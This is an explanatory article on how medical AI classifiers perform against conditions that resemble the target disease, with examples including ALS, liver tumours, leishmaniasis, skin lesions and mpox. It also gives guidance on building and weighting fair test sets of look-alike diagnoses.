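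Raising the threshold to 0.5 brought the specificity for every mimic above 85%. Among patients with peripheral neuropathy, false positives fell from 6,926 to 2,074. However, the higher threshold also missed 117 more cases of ALS, bringing the total to 182 out of 689. Which threshold is better depends partly on how common each condition is at the clinic, which the section "What do test results on look-alikes mean for use in a clinic?" covers.

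Martinez-Thompson and colleagues don't give an AUROC for each mimic, but their two thresholds allow a rough estimate. Each threshold gives one point on the curve of sensitivity against false positive rate, and joining the points with straight lines gives an area of about 0.83 for both inclusion body myositis and peripheral neuropathy. The same method gives 0.92 for the controls, a little below their actual 0.95. The hardest mimics therefore lowered this model's AUROC by about 0.09, much less than sick controls lowered MedSigLIP's. The specificity of 43% is due in large part to the low threshold.

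Martinez-Thompson and colleagues stress that ALS patients' scores differed from those of every other group, with p-values below 0.00001. With groups this large, though, even a modest difference in average scores would be statistically significant, and a doctor needs to know how much the scores overlap. The researchers also suggest that doctors treat the model's output as a probability instead of a yes or no. But a model trained only on motor neuron disease and normal results cannot give the probability of ALS in someone who may have neuropathy.

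Age and sex could have exaggerated the effect of some mimics. The model used age, sex and body mass index along with the nerve signals. In training, the patients with motor neuron disease had a median age of 64, compared with 51 for the controls, and more of them were men. The researchers matched the test controls on age and sex but don't report doing so for the mimics. If patients with a particular mimic were older or more often male, the model might have given them higher scores for that reason alone.

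### When healthy controls might be enough

Some mimics may not affect the part of the body that a test examines. Kocar, Behler and colleagues used brain scans to separate 404 patients with ALS from 98 healthy controls, with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.91 (*Multiparametric Microstructural MRI and Machine Learning Classification Yields High Diagnostic Accuracy*, 2021). They advise against using their model in a clinic and say a proper clinical classifier has to include mimics, because doctors wrongly suspect these patients of having ALS.

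But Kocar and colleagues also point out that many ALS mimics are peripheral neuropathies, in which a brain scan looks normal. Training on healthy controls and then fine-tuning on mimics might therefore be sufficient. By this reasoning, a patient with neuropathy resembles a healthy control on a brain scan but not in an F-wave study, which records from the damaged nerve. Kocar and colleagues did not test this training approach, and it would not help with mimics that change the brain.

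The Mayo Clinic model's specificity ranged from 43% to 87% at a single threshold, depending on the controls. Summaries of the field can look far better. Kitaoka, Uchihashi and colleagues (2025), in *Role and Potential of Artificial Intelligence in Biomarker Discovery*, cite a meta-analysis of 34 studies of AI for ALS with a pooled sensitivity of 94.3% and specificity of 98.9%, though they add that the quality of the evidence remains a concern.

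### Liver tumours in similar patients

Accuracy can also fall when the controls all have the same look-alike condition but their background changes. In *Deep Learning for Approaching Hepatocellular Carcinoma Ultrasound Screening Dilemma* (2022), Zhang, Hou and colleagues trained five image networks to tell the most common primary liver cancer from focal nodular hyperplasia, a benign growth that can look similar on ultrasound. Surgery had confirmed every diagnosis, and there were no healthy controls.

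The model cohort of 305 patients, used for training and internal checks, included people with and without hepatitis B. The test cohort was meant to be harder, so all 102 patients in it had a history of hepatitis B and a normal level of alpha-fetoprotein, a blood protein that often rises in liver cancer. The networks' AUROCs fell from 0.96–1.00 in the model cohort to 0.78–0.94 in the test cohort. Sensitivity in the test cohort was 88% to 96%, but specificity was 77% for the best network and 54% to 62% for the other four.

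Some of this fall is probably due to overfitting, because the model cohort includes the images that the networks trained on. Zhang and colleagues also ran a cross-validation, repeatedly holding back a fifth of the model cohort for testing. The best network was right on 97% to 99% of the held-back images, compared with 86% in the test cohort, which suggests that the difference in patients also contributed to the fall.

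In that check, however, the networks may have been tested on new images of growths already used to train them. The percentages correspond to about 1,000 images in total, but the model cohort had only 310 growths, so some growths must have appeared in more than one image.

The published counts suggest another explanation. Only 50 of the 198 patients with a benign growth had hepatitis B, and the test cohort needed about that many, so nearly all of them must have gone into it. In the model cohort, almost every benign growth was therefore in an uninfected liver, while most of the cancers were in infected ones. Hepatitis B can scar the liver, so a network could have done well by recognising liver damage instead of cancer. It would then classify benign growths in infected livers as cancer, which fits the high sensitivity and low specificity in the test cohort.

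Even the harder test may have been too easy, because half of the patients with cancer had cirrhosis (severe scarring of the liver) and none of those with a benign growth did. All 25 patients with cirrhosis in the test cohort must therefore have had cancer, and a network could have classified them correctly from the scarring alone. Zhang and colleagues say that future studies should add other growths common in people monitored for liver cancer, such as the regenerative nodules that form in cirrhotic livers.

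### How study design inflates accuracy

Researchers have also compared results across many studies to see whether certain designs produce higher accuracy. They usually measure accuracy with the diagnostic odds ratio, which *Prediction of oncogene mutation status in non-small cell lung cancer* defines as:

(sensitivity × specificity) / [(1 − sensitivity) × (1 − specificity)]

A useless test has a diagnostic odds ratio of 1. A test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity has a ratio of (0.8 × 0.8)/(0.2 × 0.2), or 16. To judge a study design, researchers divide the ratio in studies that use it by the ratio in studies that don't, which gives the relative diagnostic odds ratio (RDOR). *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that an RDOR above 1 means the design overestimates accuracy. The RDOR can miss a bias that raises sensitivity while lowering specificity, because the two effects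 may cancel out.

Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, examined 218 evaluations of medical tests, comparing case-control studies with studies of an ordinary clinical population. Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) similarly analysed 487 other studies and looked separately at those that compared severe cases with healthy controls. Crowley, Tan and Ioannidis (2020), in *Empirical assessment of bias in machine learning diagnostic test accuracy studies*, analysed 281 sets of results from machine-learning tools.

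The last column below applies each RDOR to a test whose true sensitivity and specificity are both 80%, assuming both rise equally.

| Analysis | Design | RDOR (95% interval) | An 80% test would appear to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lijmer and colleagues | Separate cases and controls | 3.0 (2.0 to 4.5) | 87% |
| Rutjes and colleagues | Severe cases, healthy controls | 4.9 (0.6 to 37) | 90% |
| Rutjes and colleagues | Other case-control designs | 1.1 (0.4 to 3.4) | 81% |
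| Crowley and colleagues | Case-control, machine learning | 1.27 (0.97 to 1.66) | 82% |

The figure of 4.9 is the most relevant to healthy controls but also the least certain. Its interval is so wide that this design could make an 80% accurate test look anywhere from 76% to 96% accurate. Only five of the 487 studies used the design, and they came from two meta-analyses with very different results. Accuracy was severely inflated for a laboratory test for certain bacterial infections, but much less for a questionnaire about alcohol abuse.

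This figure also combines the effects of severe cases and healthy controls, so it doesn't show how much of the inflation came from the controls. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* found consistent evidence that case-control designs affect accuracy. Across the biases it examined, effects were generally stronger on sensitivity than on specificity, so case severity may account for a good part of the 4.9.

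The interval from Lijmer and colleagues is much narrower. Rutjes and colleagues attribute part of the difference to method, because their analysis allowed the effect of a design to vary between kinds of test. Lijmer and colleagues assumed the effect was the same for every kind, which gives a more precise answer only if the assumption holds.

The machine-learning figure of 1.27 covers all case-control designs, not only those with healthy controls. Its interval includes 1, so the data are compatible with no inflation. Another 28% of the studies did not report their design, and these had an RDOR of 2.11 (1.43 to 3.1). If many of them were case-control studies, 1.27 is too low. Crowley and colleagues also found that 44% of studies used internal validation without proper safeguards, which could inflate results whichever controls were used.

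In the ALS study, the same model lost much more accuracy against some diseases than others. At the 0.12 threshold, its diagnostic odds ratio was about 62 against people with no abnormality and about 7 against people with inclusion body myositis, which is lower by a factor of 8.4. The factor was 5.8 for peripheral neuropathy, 1.8 for cervical radiculopathy and 1.4 for lumbar radiculopathy.

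## What happens when patients have diagnoses the model never saw?

When a patient's diagnosis was absent from the training data, a model usually gives one of its existing answers, often the target disease. In a field test, a phone app for leishmaniasis wrongly flagged 70% of skin lesions with unseen diagnoses as leishmaniasis. But it also wrongly flagged 58% of lesions with other diagnoses that were in its training data, so unfamiliarity was at most part of the problem.

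### A phone app in the Amazon

Cutaneous leishmaniasis, a skin infection spread by sandflies, causes ulcers and lumps, as many other diseases do. Community health workers in the Brazilian Amazon are often the first to see these patients. *Feasibility study of an AI-powered mobile app to support cutaneous leishmaniasis diagnosis* (Okita, Pinheiro and colleagues, 2026) describes an app to help these workers decide whom to refer to a doctor. One model outlines the lesion in a photograph, and another decides whether it appears to be leishmaniasis.

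The researchers developed the app on 1,224 photographs. Half showed leishmaniasis, and the other half, the controls, showed conditions from its differential diagnosis, including skin cancer, several kinds of ulcer and a fungal infection called sporotrichosis. The app's negative result, that a lesion does not appear to be leishmaniasis, is correct for any other disease, even one absent from training.

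Health workers and other staff then tried the app at two referral centres that had also supplied training photographs. They photographed 386 lesions, but 145 never received a final diagnosis. The researchers excluded those and 35 duplicate or poor images, leaving 206 lesions. They analysed all 206, then repeated the analysis without the 69 whose diagnoses were not in the training data.

| True diagnosis | Lesions | Called leishmaniasis | Correct |
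|---|---|---|---|
| Leishmaniasis | 92 | 85 | 92% |
| Other, in the training data | 45 | 26 | 42% |
| Other, not in the training data | 69 | 48 | 30% |
| All other diagnoses | 114 | 74 | 35% |

Okita and colleagues report specificities of 42% (19 of 45 correct) and 35% (40 of 114 correct). Subtracting the first set of counts from the second leaves 21 of 69 correct, which gives the 30%. Sensitivity was 92% in both analyses because they used the same 92 leishmaniasis cases.

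The difference between 42% and 30% could easily be due to chance. Its 95% interval runs from 30 points in favour of the familiar diagnoses to 6 points in favour of the unseen ones. If the true specificities were equal, a gap this large would appear about one time in five. These figures overstate the precision because some patients contributed several lesions. A study would need roughly 260 lesions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size.

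The poor result on familiar diagnoses is more certain. The app classified 19 of 45 such lesions correctly, which gives a 95% interval for specificity of 29% to 57%, so it probably misclassifies more than four in ten.

These errors varied by disease. The app wrongly flagged more than half of the lesions from leprosy and sporotrichosis, about a third of the skin cancers and none of the venous ulcers, though each group was small. Sporotrichosis looks very much like leishmaniasis, so training on it may not have been enough for the app to tell them apart. The leprosy result is harder to interpret because Okita and colleagues count leprosy as a familiar diagnosis but do not list it among the training diagnoses, though that list may be incomplete. If leprosy was absent from training, the 42% figure includes both seen and unseen diagnoses.

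Okita and colleagues say the app tends to call unfamiliar lesions positive because they designed it to avoid missing cases. That design would raise false positives for every disease, so it can't explain why the app might do worse on unseen diagnoses than on familiar ones. A more specific reason they suggest is that the training photographs mostly showed raised or ulcerated lesions. In the field, the false positive rate was 21.3% for raised or ulcerated lesions and 68.8% for other kinds, such as blisters, cysts and scaly plaques, which look less like leishmaniasis.

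However, those two rates are hard to reconcile with the totals. They would produce 74 false positives among 114 lesions only if about nine in ten of the lesions were blisters, cysts, plaques and the like. But 45 of the 114 had diagnoses from the training data, which consisted mainly of raised or ulcerated lesions.

### An impossible specificity

Okita and colleagues also tested the two models together before the field trial. They report a sensitivity of 0.76, a specificity of 0.49, an accuracy of 0.81 and a positive predictive value (PPV, the share of positive results that are correct) of 0.84. These figures cannot all be right, because accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity and must lie between 0.49 and 0.76 whatever the mix of patients.

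The specificity is probably the incorrect figure. If half of the test images showed leishmaniasis, as in the full data set, an accuracy of 0.81 would require a specificity of 0.86. Calculating the specificity from the PPV gives almost the same number.

If specificity in development was 86%, it fell to 42% in the field on familiar diagnoses alone, which would conflict with Okita and colleagues' view that those results were in line with development. Sensitivity rose from 76% to 92% at the same time, so part of the change may be that the app called more lesions of every kind positive.

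The diagnostic odds ratio reflects both changes. It would have been about 19 in development, and in the field it was 8.9 against familiar diagnoses and 5.3 against unseen ones. This suggests that moving to the field caused more of the loss than the new diagnoses did. But the figure of 19 is rough, because the classification model's test set had only 64 images.

### The 2019 skin-image contest

The 2019 challenge of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), the contest with a "not trained" category, tested unseen diagnoses on a much larger scale. Sixty-four teams entered. Of the 8,238 test images, 2,047 belonged to that category (Ma, Han and Liu, 2026, *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification*).

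Combalia and colleagues divided the unlisted conditions into five types. The table gives average results for the top 25 algorithms. "Called malignant" combines the answers melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma.

| Unlisted condition | Most common answer | Called malignant | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scar | Basal cell carcinoma (44%) | 57% | 10% |
| Normal variant, such as a darker patch | Melanoma (31%) | 53% | 12% |
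| Inflammation, such as eczema | Basal cell carcinoma (36%) | 48% | 10% |
| Benign growth | Basal cell carcinoma (28%) | 39% | 11% |
| Infection | Benign keratosis (18%) | 30% | 14% |

Combalia and colleagues think colour explains many of these errors, because basal cell carcinomas are pink and so were most of the unlisted lesions. Colour could also explain the melanoma answers for normal variants, since many melanomas are dark.

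The top 25 algorithms correctly labelled 11% of the unlisted images as "not trained", which Combalia and colleagues liken to random guessing among nine categories. That comparison is a little harsh, because the algorithms gave this label to only 2% to 8% of images in each of the eight known categories. They used it more often when it was correct, but not often enough to be useful.

The algorithm with the best overall score labelled only 1.6% of the unlisted images correctly. It could still win because the contest averaged accuracy over the nine categories, giving the unlisted images one-ninth of the weight although they made up a quarter of the test. A team that got every unlisted image wrong would therefore have lost at most 11 percentage points. The winner's overall score was 63.6%, which implies an average of about 71% on the eight known conditions.

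To handle unseen diagnoses, the best-performing team trained on outside images of healthy skin, warts, cysts and other benign changes. *Skin Lesion Classification Using Ensembles of Multi-Resolution EfficientNets with Meta Data* (2019) describes an entry that used outside data for this purpose. *Skin cancer detection based on deep learning and entropy* (2019) describes another entry that used entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability among the diagnoses. An even spread suggests that no diagnosis stands out.

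Algorithms that did well on known diseases did poorly on conditions absent from their training data. On the images used to compare algorithms with dermatologists, the top three algorithms correctly identified 70% of melanomas and 76% of moles, compared with 62% and 56% for the dermatologists. On conditions absent from the training data, the algorithms were right only 1% of the time, far less often than the dermatologists.

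Switching to more realistic images lowered scores more than adding unseen diagnoses did. Excluding unseen diagnoses, the median score across all submissions was 68% on an older, well-controlled image collection and 49% on images from a Barcelona hospital that better reflected clinical practice, a difference of 19 points. Adding unseen diagnoses to the Barcelona images lowered the median by another 7 points, to 42%, though the size of that drop depends on how much weight the contest gave them.

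### What later researchers did with the unknown category

Much of the later work on ISIC images avoided or replaced the contest's unknown category. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning* (2021) gives a practical reason: the test set was not public. The researchers instead withheld dermatofibroma and vascular lesions, two of the eight known conditions, from training because they had the fewest images.

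*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Dermoscopic Image Classification* (2021) withheld actinic keratosis, a rough patch caused by sun damage. This is a harder test because actinic keratosis resembles other conditions on the list. In the 2019 contest, even algorithms trained on it misclassified 16% of these images as benign keratosis and 15% as basal cell carcinoma.

Other researchers dropped the unknown images. *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model* (2025) excluded images with that label as "not suitable for classification". *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging Using Multi-Exit Class Activation Maps* (2025) used 6,191 ISIC test images, exactly the number left after removing the 2,047 unknowns. Its unfamiliar cases were chest X-rays, head CT scans and everyday photographs. These are far out-of-distribution, so a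 program that recognizes them as unfamiliar may still mistake a scar for cancer.

Ma and colleagues did use the contest's full test set, including the unknown images. Their model labels an image "unknown" if it gives no listed diagnosis a probability of at least 60%. Its overall accuracy was 70%, but little can be inferred from this about the unknown images, because its accuracy on the known conditions could have been anywhere from 60%, if it got every unknown image right, to 93%, if it got them all wrong. Their detailed comparisons of model versions used validation images with no unknown category. The section "Can a model tell that a case lies outside what it knows?" covers methods for detecting such cases.

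### Mpox and the wrong look-alikes

A developer can include look-alike diseases in training and still choose ones that a clinic rarely sees. Mpox is a viral infection that causes a rash and sores, and a global outbreak in 2022 prompted several attempts to recognise it from photographs. *Using AI to Differentiate Mpox From Common Skin Lesions* (2024) notes that earlier studies compared it with chickenpox, smallpox, cowpox and measles. Smallpox no longer circulates and cowpox is rare. That list leaves out herpes, genital warts, syphilis and molluscum contagiosum (a viral infection that causes small bumps), which a sexual health clinic does see.

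Researchers at a sexual health clinic in Melbourne therefore built a model for the conditions they saw there. They used 635 images of mpox, 250 of healthy skin, and 1,315 of the four infections above or non-infectious skin disease. Their best model had an AUROC of 0.928 on test images, which rose to 0.982 when they cropped the images to the lesion.

The source of the images could have inflated these results. All the non-mpox images came from the clinic, but only 86 of the mpox images did. Another 271 mpox images came from web searches, so a model could do fairly well by telling web pictures from clinic photographs. Heat maps of the uncropped images showed that the background sometimes influenced the answer. Cropping removes much of the background but not differences in lighting or resolution.

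The external test had the same weakness, because its mpox images came from a public data set and its other images came from the clinic. The best AUROC there was 0.990, higher than in the main test, possibly because the mpox images were already cropped or because the two groups came from different sources. Every condition in these tests was also in the training data, so the study shows how to choose more relevant comparisons but not how the model handles unseen diagnoses.

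Another group of researchers trained an mpox model on 12,563 images and tested it on a far wider range of diseases, using 158 images of mpox and 126,477 of other skin conditions. Sensitivity was 91% and specificity was 89.8%. The false positive rate ranged from 3.4% to 22.0% depending on which image collection the other conditions came from.

The rate varied even more by disease. It was 43% for orf, a viral infection that people catch from sheep and goats, 35% for chickenpox and 27% for molluscum contagiosum. Human experts also struggle to tell orf from mpox. But the highest rate, 48%, was for Ehlers–Danlos syndrome, an inherited disorder of connective tissue that is not among the usual mimics of mpox. Only 20 of the training images showed it, which may be why the model failed. The rate for sunburn, a common condition, was 27%.

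### Diagnoses that were rare in training

A model's list of possible diagnoses can include conditions that barely appeared in its training data. In *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025) studied a Google model that uses photographs and patient information to rank 419 skin conditions. Only 204 conditions were the main diagnosis in any of its 41,290 training cases.

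The researchers, many of them at Google, ran the model on cases from 22 clinics in the San Francisco area. They counted an answer as correct if the model's top three diagnoses included the one that a panel of dermatologists considered most likely. Accuracy was 82.6% on new cases from the model's original sources. At the clinics, it was 73.6% on photographs taken by clinicians and 70.7% on those taken by patients. The difference between the two types of photographs could be due to chance.

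Age, sex and skin tone were not associated with the model's errors, but the study included few patients with very dark skin and could have missed a difference for them. Image quality mattered only when clothes or background filled much of the picture. The category of skin condition also mattered. Acne, eczema, psoriasis and moles were more common in the original data, while the clinics saw more infections, such as ringworm and shingles.

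To test whether this explained the loss, Rikhye and colleagues resampled the clinic cases to match the original mix of conditions. The model's accuracy rose to 83.6% on clinicians' photographs and 79.1% on patients'. The accuracy of the clinics' own dermatologists changed by less than two points, so the resampled cases were not simply easier.

The researchers also did the reverse, resampling the original cases to match the clinics. Accuracy fell from 82.6% to 78.9%, less than half of the loss seen at the clinics. The first comparison suggested that the mix of conditions explains most or all of the loss, but this one suggests a smaller share. One possible reason is that the resampling matched only 11 broad categories, so it could increase the share of infections without reproducing the particular infections seen at the clinics.

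Rikhye and colleagues then tried several corrections, using a fifth of the clinic cases to make them and the rest to test them.

| Correction | Clinicians' photos | Patients' photos |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6% | 69.7% |
| Adjust the scores to the clinics' mix | 76.8% | 77.8% |
| Retrain on original cases, resampled to that mix | 78.1% | 78.4% |
| Retrain with randomly chosen clinic cases added | 74.2% | 77.1% |
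| Retrain with mostly unfamiliar conditions added | 83.7% | 80.2% |
| Same additions, retraining only the final layer | 84.8% | 83.4% |
| Same as above, with adjusted scores | 85.9% | 84.2% |
| Dermatologists, for comparison | 77.8% | 86.8% |

Adjusting the scores helped even though it taught the model nothing new about what any disease looks like. This suggests that the model had often identified the right condition but ranked it too low. When the researchers let it list more than three diagnoses for uncertain cases, its accuracy without any correction was 84.6% on clinicians' photographs and 82.5% on patients'.

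Such an adjustment can help only if the right diagnosis is on the list. Rikhye and colleagues dropped diagnoses that did not fit any of the 419 conditions, so their results apply more to rare diagnoses than to ones entirely outside the model's scope.

Adding clinic cases worked better when the researchers favoured conditions that were uncommon in the original data. Accuracy was 9.5 points higher than with randomly chosen cases on clinicians' photographs, but only 3.1 points higher on patients' photographs, where the 95% intervals overlapped widely. Retraining only the final layer, which turns the features extracted from a case into a score for each diagnosis, worked about as well as retraining the whole model and took much less computation.

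## How is a fair test set of look-alike conditions built and scored?

A fair test set covers the look-alike conditions seen at a particular clinic, in patients with confirmed diagnoses. Researchers score the model on each condition separately, then weight the results by how common each condition is at that clinic. Based on the ALS model's published results, its overall specificity at the same threshold would be about 80% at one hypothetical clinic and 60% at another because the clinics see different mixes of conditions.

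### Building the set

*The Challenge Dataset* (Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues, 2022) describes how a hospital can assemble difficult cases to check a model before using it. Adapted to look-alike conditions, the procedure has six steps.

1. State the intended use, including the patients, the setting and the decision that the model will inform. A model that looks for amyloidosis among patients with thick hearts needs different controls from one that screens everybody who has a heart ultrasound.
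2. List the differential diagnosis for that clinic. Doctors can name the conditions they consider, and records of final diagnoses can add others and show roughly how common each one is.
3. Rank the mimics by how often they occur, how closely they resemble the target disease and how much harm a mix-up would do.
4. Collect patients with each mimic, preferably from the same hospitals and years as the confirmed cases.
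5. Verify every diagnosis with the reference standard, for the mimics as well as the target disease.
6. Choose the threshold using other patients, and fix it before running the model on the test set.

The rankings in step 3 can differ. A common mimic affects overall specificity most, but a rare one may belong in the test because mistaking it for the target condition would be dangerous. *NeuroVLM-Bench* (2026), a test of AI models on neurological images, includes brain abscesses, which can look like an aggressive tumour on a scan. An abscess may need antibiotics, while a tumour may need surgery.

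In step 5, the people who decide the diagnosis should not see the model's output and, where possible, should not rely on the same data as the model. In the BNP study of breathless emergency patients, two cardiologists decided who had heart failure by reading medical records that included the chest X-ray. The best clinical predictor of heart failure was then an enlarged heart on the X-ray. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* calls this unsurprising because the X-ray had helped to determine the diagnosis. The same problem can arise when radiologists label the images that a model will read.

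Step 6 guards against picking whichever threshold gives the best result. In the 2006 analysis by Rutjes and colleagues, studies that chose the threshold after seeing the results had a diagnostic odds ratio 1.3 times as high as those that fixed it in advance. The confidence interval was 0.8 to 1.9, so there may be no true effect.

Developers who see the test results can adjust their model to do well on the same patients next time. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), non-binding guidance from the US regulator on software that marks possible abnormalities in scans, therefore discourages reusing test data. If companies do reuse cases, it recommends drawing them at random from a larger, growing database, limiting how often each one is used and showing developers only summary results. But a summary that lists specificity for each mimic can still show developers which disease to work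 on.

### Four ways to define a hard case

The simplest way to choose mimics is to ask experts which diseases they confuse with the target. This is quick and brings in rare but dangerous conditions, but it can miss conditions that a model confuses with the target and doctors don't. For example, a test based on the usual list of mpox mimics would not have revealed one mpox model's errors on Ehlers–Danlos syndrome.

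Researchers can instead include every patient referred because a doctor suspected the target disease. The sample then contains mimics in their natural proportions, including ones that no expert thought to list. A study of a cardiac amyloidosis model did something similar with patients referred for a bone scan (see "Does training on look-alike conditions solve the problem?").

Referral depends on the referring doctors' habits, though. Rutjes and colleagues found that studies selecting patients by referral for the test had half the diagnostic odds ratio of those selecting by symptoms (interval 0.3 to 0.9). That is enough to make an 80% accurate test look 74% accurate. They speculate that doctors don't send the most obvious or least likely cases for further tests, which leaves the difficult patients in between. Such a sample suits a specialist clinic that receives these referrals, but it could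 make the model look too weak for a family doctor to use.

A computer can also measure similarity. *MedicalBench* (2026), which tests whether language models can tell if a hospital note documents a given condition, picks some of its wrong answers by comparing the names of conditions. This produced the pair "obesity" and "BMI 30–39". These are separate entries in the ICD catalogue, but most patients with one have the other, so the pair tests knowledge of coding more than of diagnosis. The choice of what to measure determines which cases count as hard. Comparing names, for example, would miss diseases that have unrelated names but can look identical on a scan. The section "Do language and vision-language models tell look-alike diagnoses apart?" covers pairs mined from intensive-care records.

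The remaining way to build a test set is to collect cases that a model has already got wrong, which is unfair to that model. Suppose two models each have a specificity of 80% on a mimic and make unrelated errors. If researchers keep only the patients with the mimic whom the first model misclassified, its specificity on the new test is 0%, while the second model's is still about 80%.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured a milder form of this with language tasks. They used each of 18 models in turn to filter out easy questions, then tested all 18 on the remaining questions. On one task, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after one of the strongest models was used as the filter. Models did especially badly when they shared a base model with the filter,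 and the ranking of the models changed depending on which one was used as the filter.

The filtered sets also contained a disproportionate number of questions on which human annotators disagreed. In medicine, these might be patients whose recorded diagnosis is wrong, so a model could be marked wrong for a correct answer. The FDA allows companies to add cases that are challenging for clinicians, such as small polyps in a test of software that detects polyps of all sizes, but advises against choosing cases based on the device's own performance.

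Past errors are still useful for deciding which diagnoses to include. If a model has misclassified several patients with leprosy, researchers can add leprosy to the test, provided they collect new leprosy cases regardless of how the model scores them.

### One gate or two

*Case-control and two-gate designs in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Rutjes, 2005) uses "gate" to mean a set of criteria for entering a study. In a single-gate study, everyone enters by the same criteria, usually a suspicion of the target disease, and the reference standard then separates those who have it from those who don't. In a two-gate study, people with the disease (cases) and people without it (controls) enter by different criteria.

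The controls in a two-gate study may be healthy or have what Rutjes calls an alternative diagnosis. *Design classification and how it is related to critical appraisal tools* describes this as another condition that often produces similar symptoms and signs. For example, enrolling everyone with a thick heart wall and then diagnosing each person would be a single-gate study. Enrolling people with biopsy-proven amyloidosis through one clinic and people with high blood pressure through another would be a two-gate study with alternative-diagnosis controls.

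A single-gate study shows how common each mimic is and includes patients with unclear findings, but it may include only two or three people with a rare mimic. A two-gate study can recruit 50 such patients, though they may be textbook cases. Rutjes considers separate sampling useful early in a test's development, but says case-control studies meant to evaluate the test's overall performance should closely resemble cross-sectional ones. Researchers could combine the two designs by using a single-gate sample for the common mimics and their frequencies, and adding separately recruited patients for the rare ones.

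AI makes single-gate studies easier because a model can run on stored scans after the diagnosis is known. But researchers can misjudge from the records which patients were suspected of having the disease. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* warns that patients with a negative reference test may have had that test for some other reason. For example, a biopsy done to check for rejection after a heart transplant may also rule out amyloidosis, even though nobody suspected it.

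Study design labels are unreliable, so readers are better off checking a study's entry criteria. In *Use of test accuracy study design labels in NICE's diagnostic guidance*, Olsen, Zhelev and colleagues (2019) examined 17 reports for NICE, a British body that issues guidance on medical tests. One report defined a single-gate study as one that recruits only patients with the target condition.

### Different hospitals, double diagnoses and unverified negatives

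If confirmed cases come from one hospital and mimics from another, a model may tell the hospitals apart instead of the diseases. MIT's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes a model that associates a disease with an irrelevant marking on one hospital's X-rays. If only the confirmed cases have the marking, the model will seem to distinguish them from the mimics very well. The Melbourne mpox study had the same weakness.

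Researchers can avoid this problem by taking both groups from each hospital and comparing them within that hospital. Where that is impossible, they can run the model on healthy people from both hospitals. If the scores differ noticeably between the hospitals, something about the hospital or its patients is affecting the model.

Some patients have both the target disease and a mimic. A patient with amyloidosis and high blood pressure counts as a case of amyloidosis, so a positive result is correct. Labeling the patient only as having high blood pressure would wrongly make that result a false positive. Leaving out everyone with two diagnoses would make the test too easy. But including them can inflate the measured sensitivity of a model that responds only to thick heart walls, because the high blood pressure may have triggered the positive result. Reporting sensitivity separately for cases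 with and without the mimic would reveal this.

People listed as not having the target disease may never have had the test that would find it. *Design classification and how it is related to critical appraisal tools* reports that in some studies of cancer tests, controls seldom received the reference standard. Suppose 10 of 100 patients in a mimic group have undiagnosed amyloidosis, and the model has a sensitivity of 90% and a true specificity of 80%. It would correctly clear 72 of the 90 real mimics and wrongly clear one of the 10 hidden cases, so its specificity would appear to be 73%.

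Including only patients who had the reference test causes a different error, because doctors order it more often when they suspect disease. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* describes a study of whether doctors and nurses could judge a newborn's jaundice by eye. The study included only babies who were going to have a blood test anyway. Sensitivity was 97% and specificity 19%, but babies with little or no visible jaundice were almost certainly under-represented, which raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. It is better to give the reference test to everyone, or to a random sample of those who would not otherwise have it.

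### Scoring each mimic

The main result is the per-mimic specificity, written Sp_k for mimic k. To estimate overall specificity at a clinic, researchers multiply each Sp_k by w_k, that mimic's share of the clinic's patients without the target disease, and add up the results:

overall specificity = Σ w_k × Sp_k

The shares must add up to 1, so people with no abnormality need their own group, as do patients with any other diagnosis.

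The table applies this to the specificities that Martinez-Thompson and colleagues reported for their ALS model at a threshold of 0.12. The two clinics and their patient shares are invented.

| Group without ALS | Specificity | Share at spine clinic | Share at nerve and muscle clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abnormality | 86.5% | 40% | 10% |
| Lumbar radiculopathy | 82.3% | 30% | 10% |
| Cervical radiculopathy | 78.2% | 20% | 10% |
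| Peripheral neuropathy | 52.5% | 10% | 60% |
| Inclusion body myositis | 43.2% | 0% | 10% |
| **Overall specificity** | | **80.2%** | **60.5%** |

For every 1,000 patients without ALS at each clinic, the model would wrongly flag 198 at the spine clinic and 395 at the nerve and muscle clinic. Raising the threshold to 0.5 would increase overall specificity to 95% at the spine clinic and 89% at the nerve and muscle clinic, but the model would miss more patients with ALS.

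Simply pooling the published patients would give a specificity of 55%, lower than at either clinic, because 14,574 of the 16,491 people without ALS had peripheral neuropathy. The size of each group in a test set often reflects how easy its patients were to find.

Some researchers deliberately balance the groups in a test set. *meval* (2025), which presents a toolbox for comparing a model's performance across subgroups, uses a test set designed to include 35 chest X-rays for each of 11 labels in each of five racial groups. This helps in measuring performance within each group, but an unweighted average across the groups would not describe performance at any particular hospital.

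Researchers should also report which mimic has the lowest specificity, because an average can hide it. In the ALS results, that mimic is inclusion body myositis at a threshold of 0.12 and peripheral neuropathy at 0.5, so it can depend on the threshold.

The weighted formula assumes that patients with a given mimic are alike from clinic to clinic. If one clinic sees more advanced neuropathy, its Sp_k may differ too, and changing the weights won't correct for that.

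*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists what a study of diagnostic AI should disclose. The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist includes the distribution of alternative diagnoses among people without the target condition, and whether researchers fixed the threshold in advance. It has no dedicated item for specificity in each alternative diagnosis.

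### How many patients?

A model that makes no errors on 30 patients with a mimic could still have a true error rate of nearly 10%. If the true rate were 10%, the chance of seeing no errors in 30 patients would be 0.9^30, or about 4%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the true error rate after no errors in n patients is about 3/n, which is 5% for 60 patients and 1% for 300.

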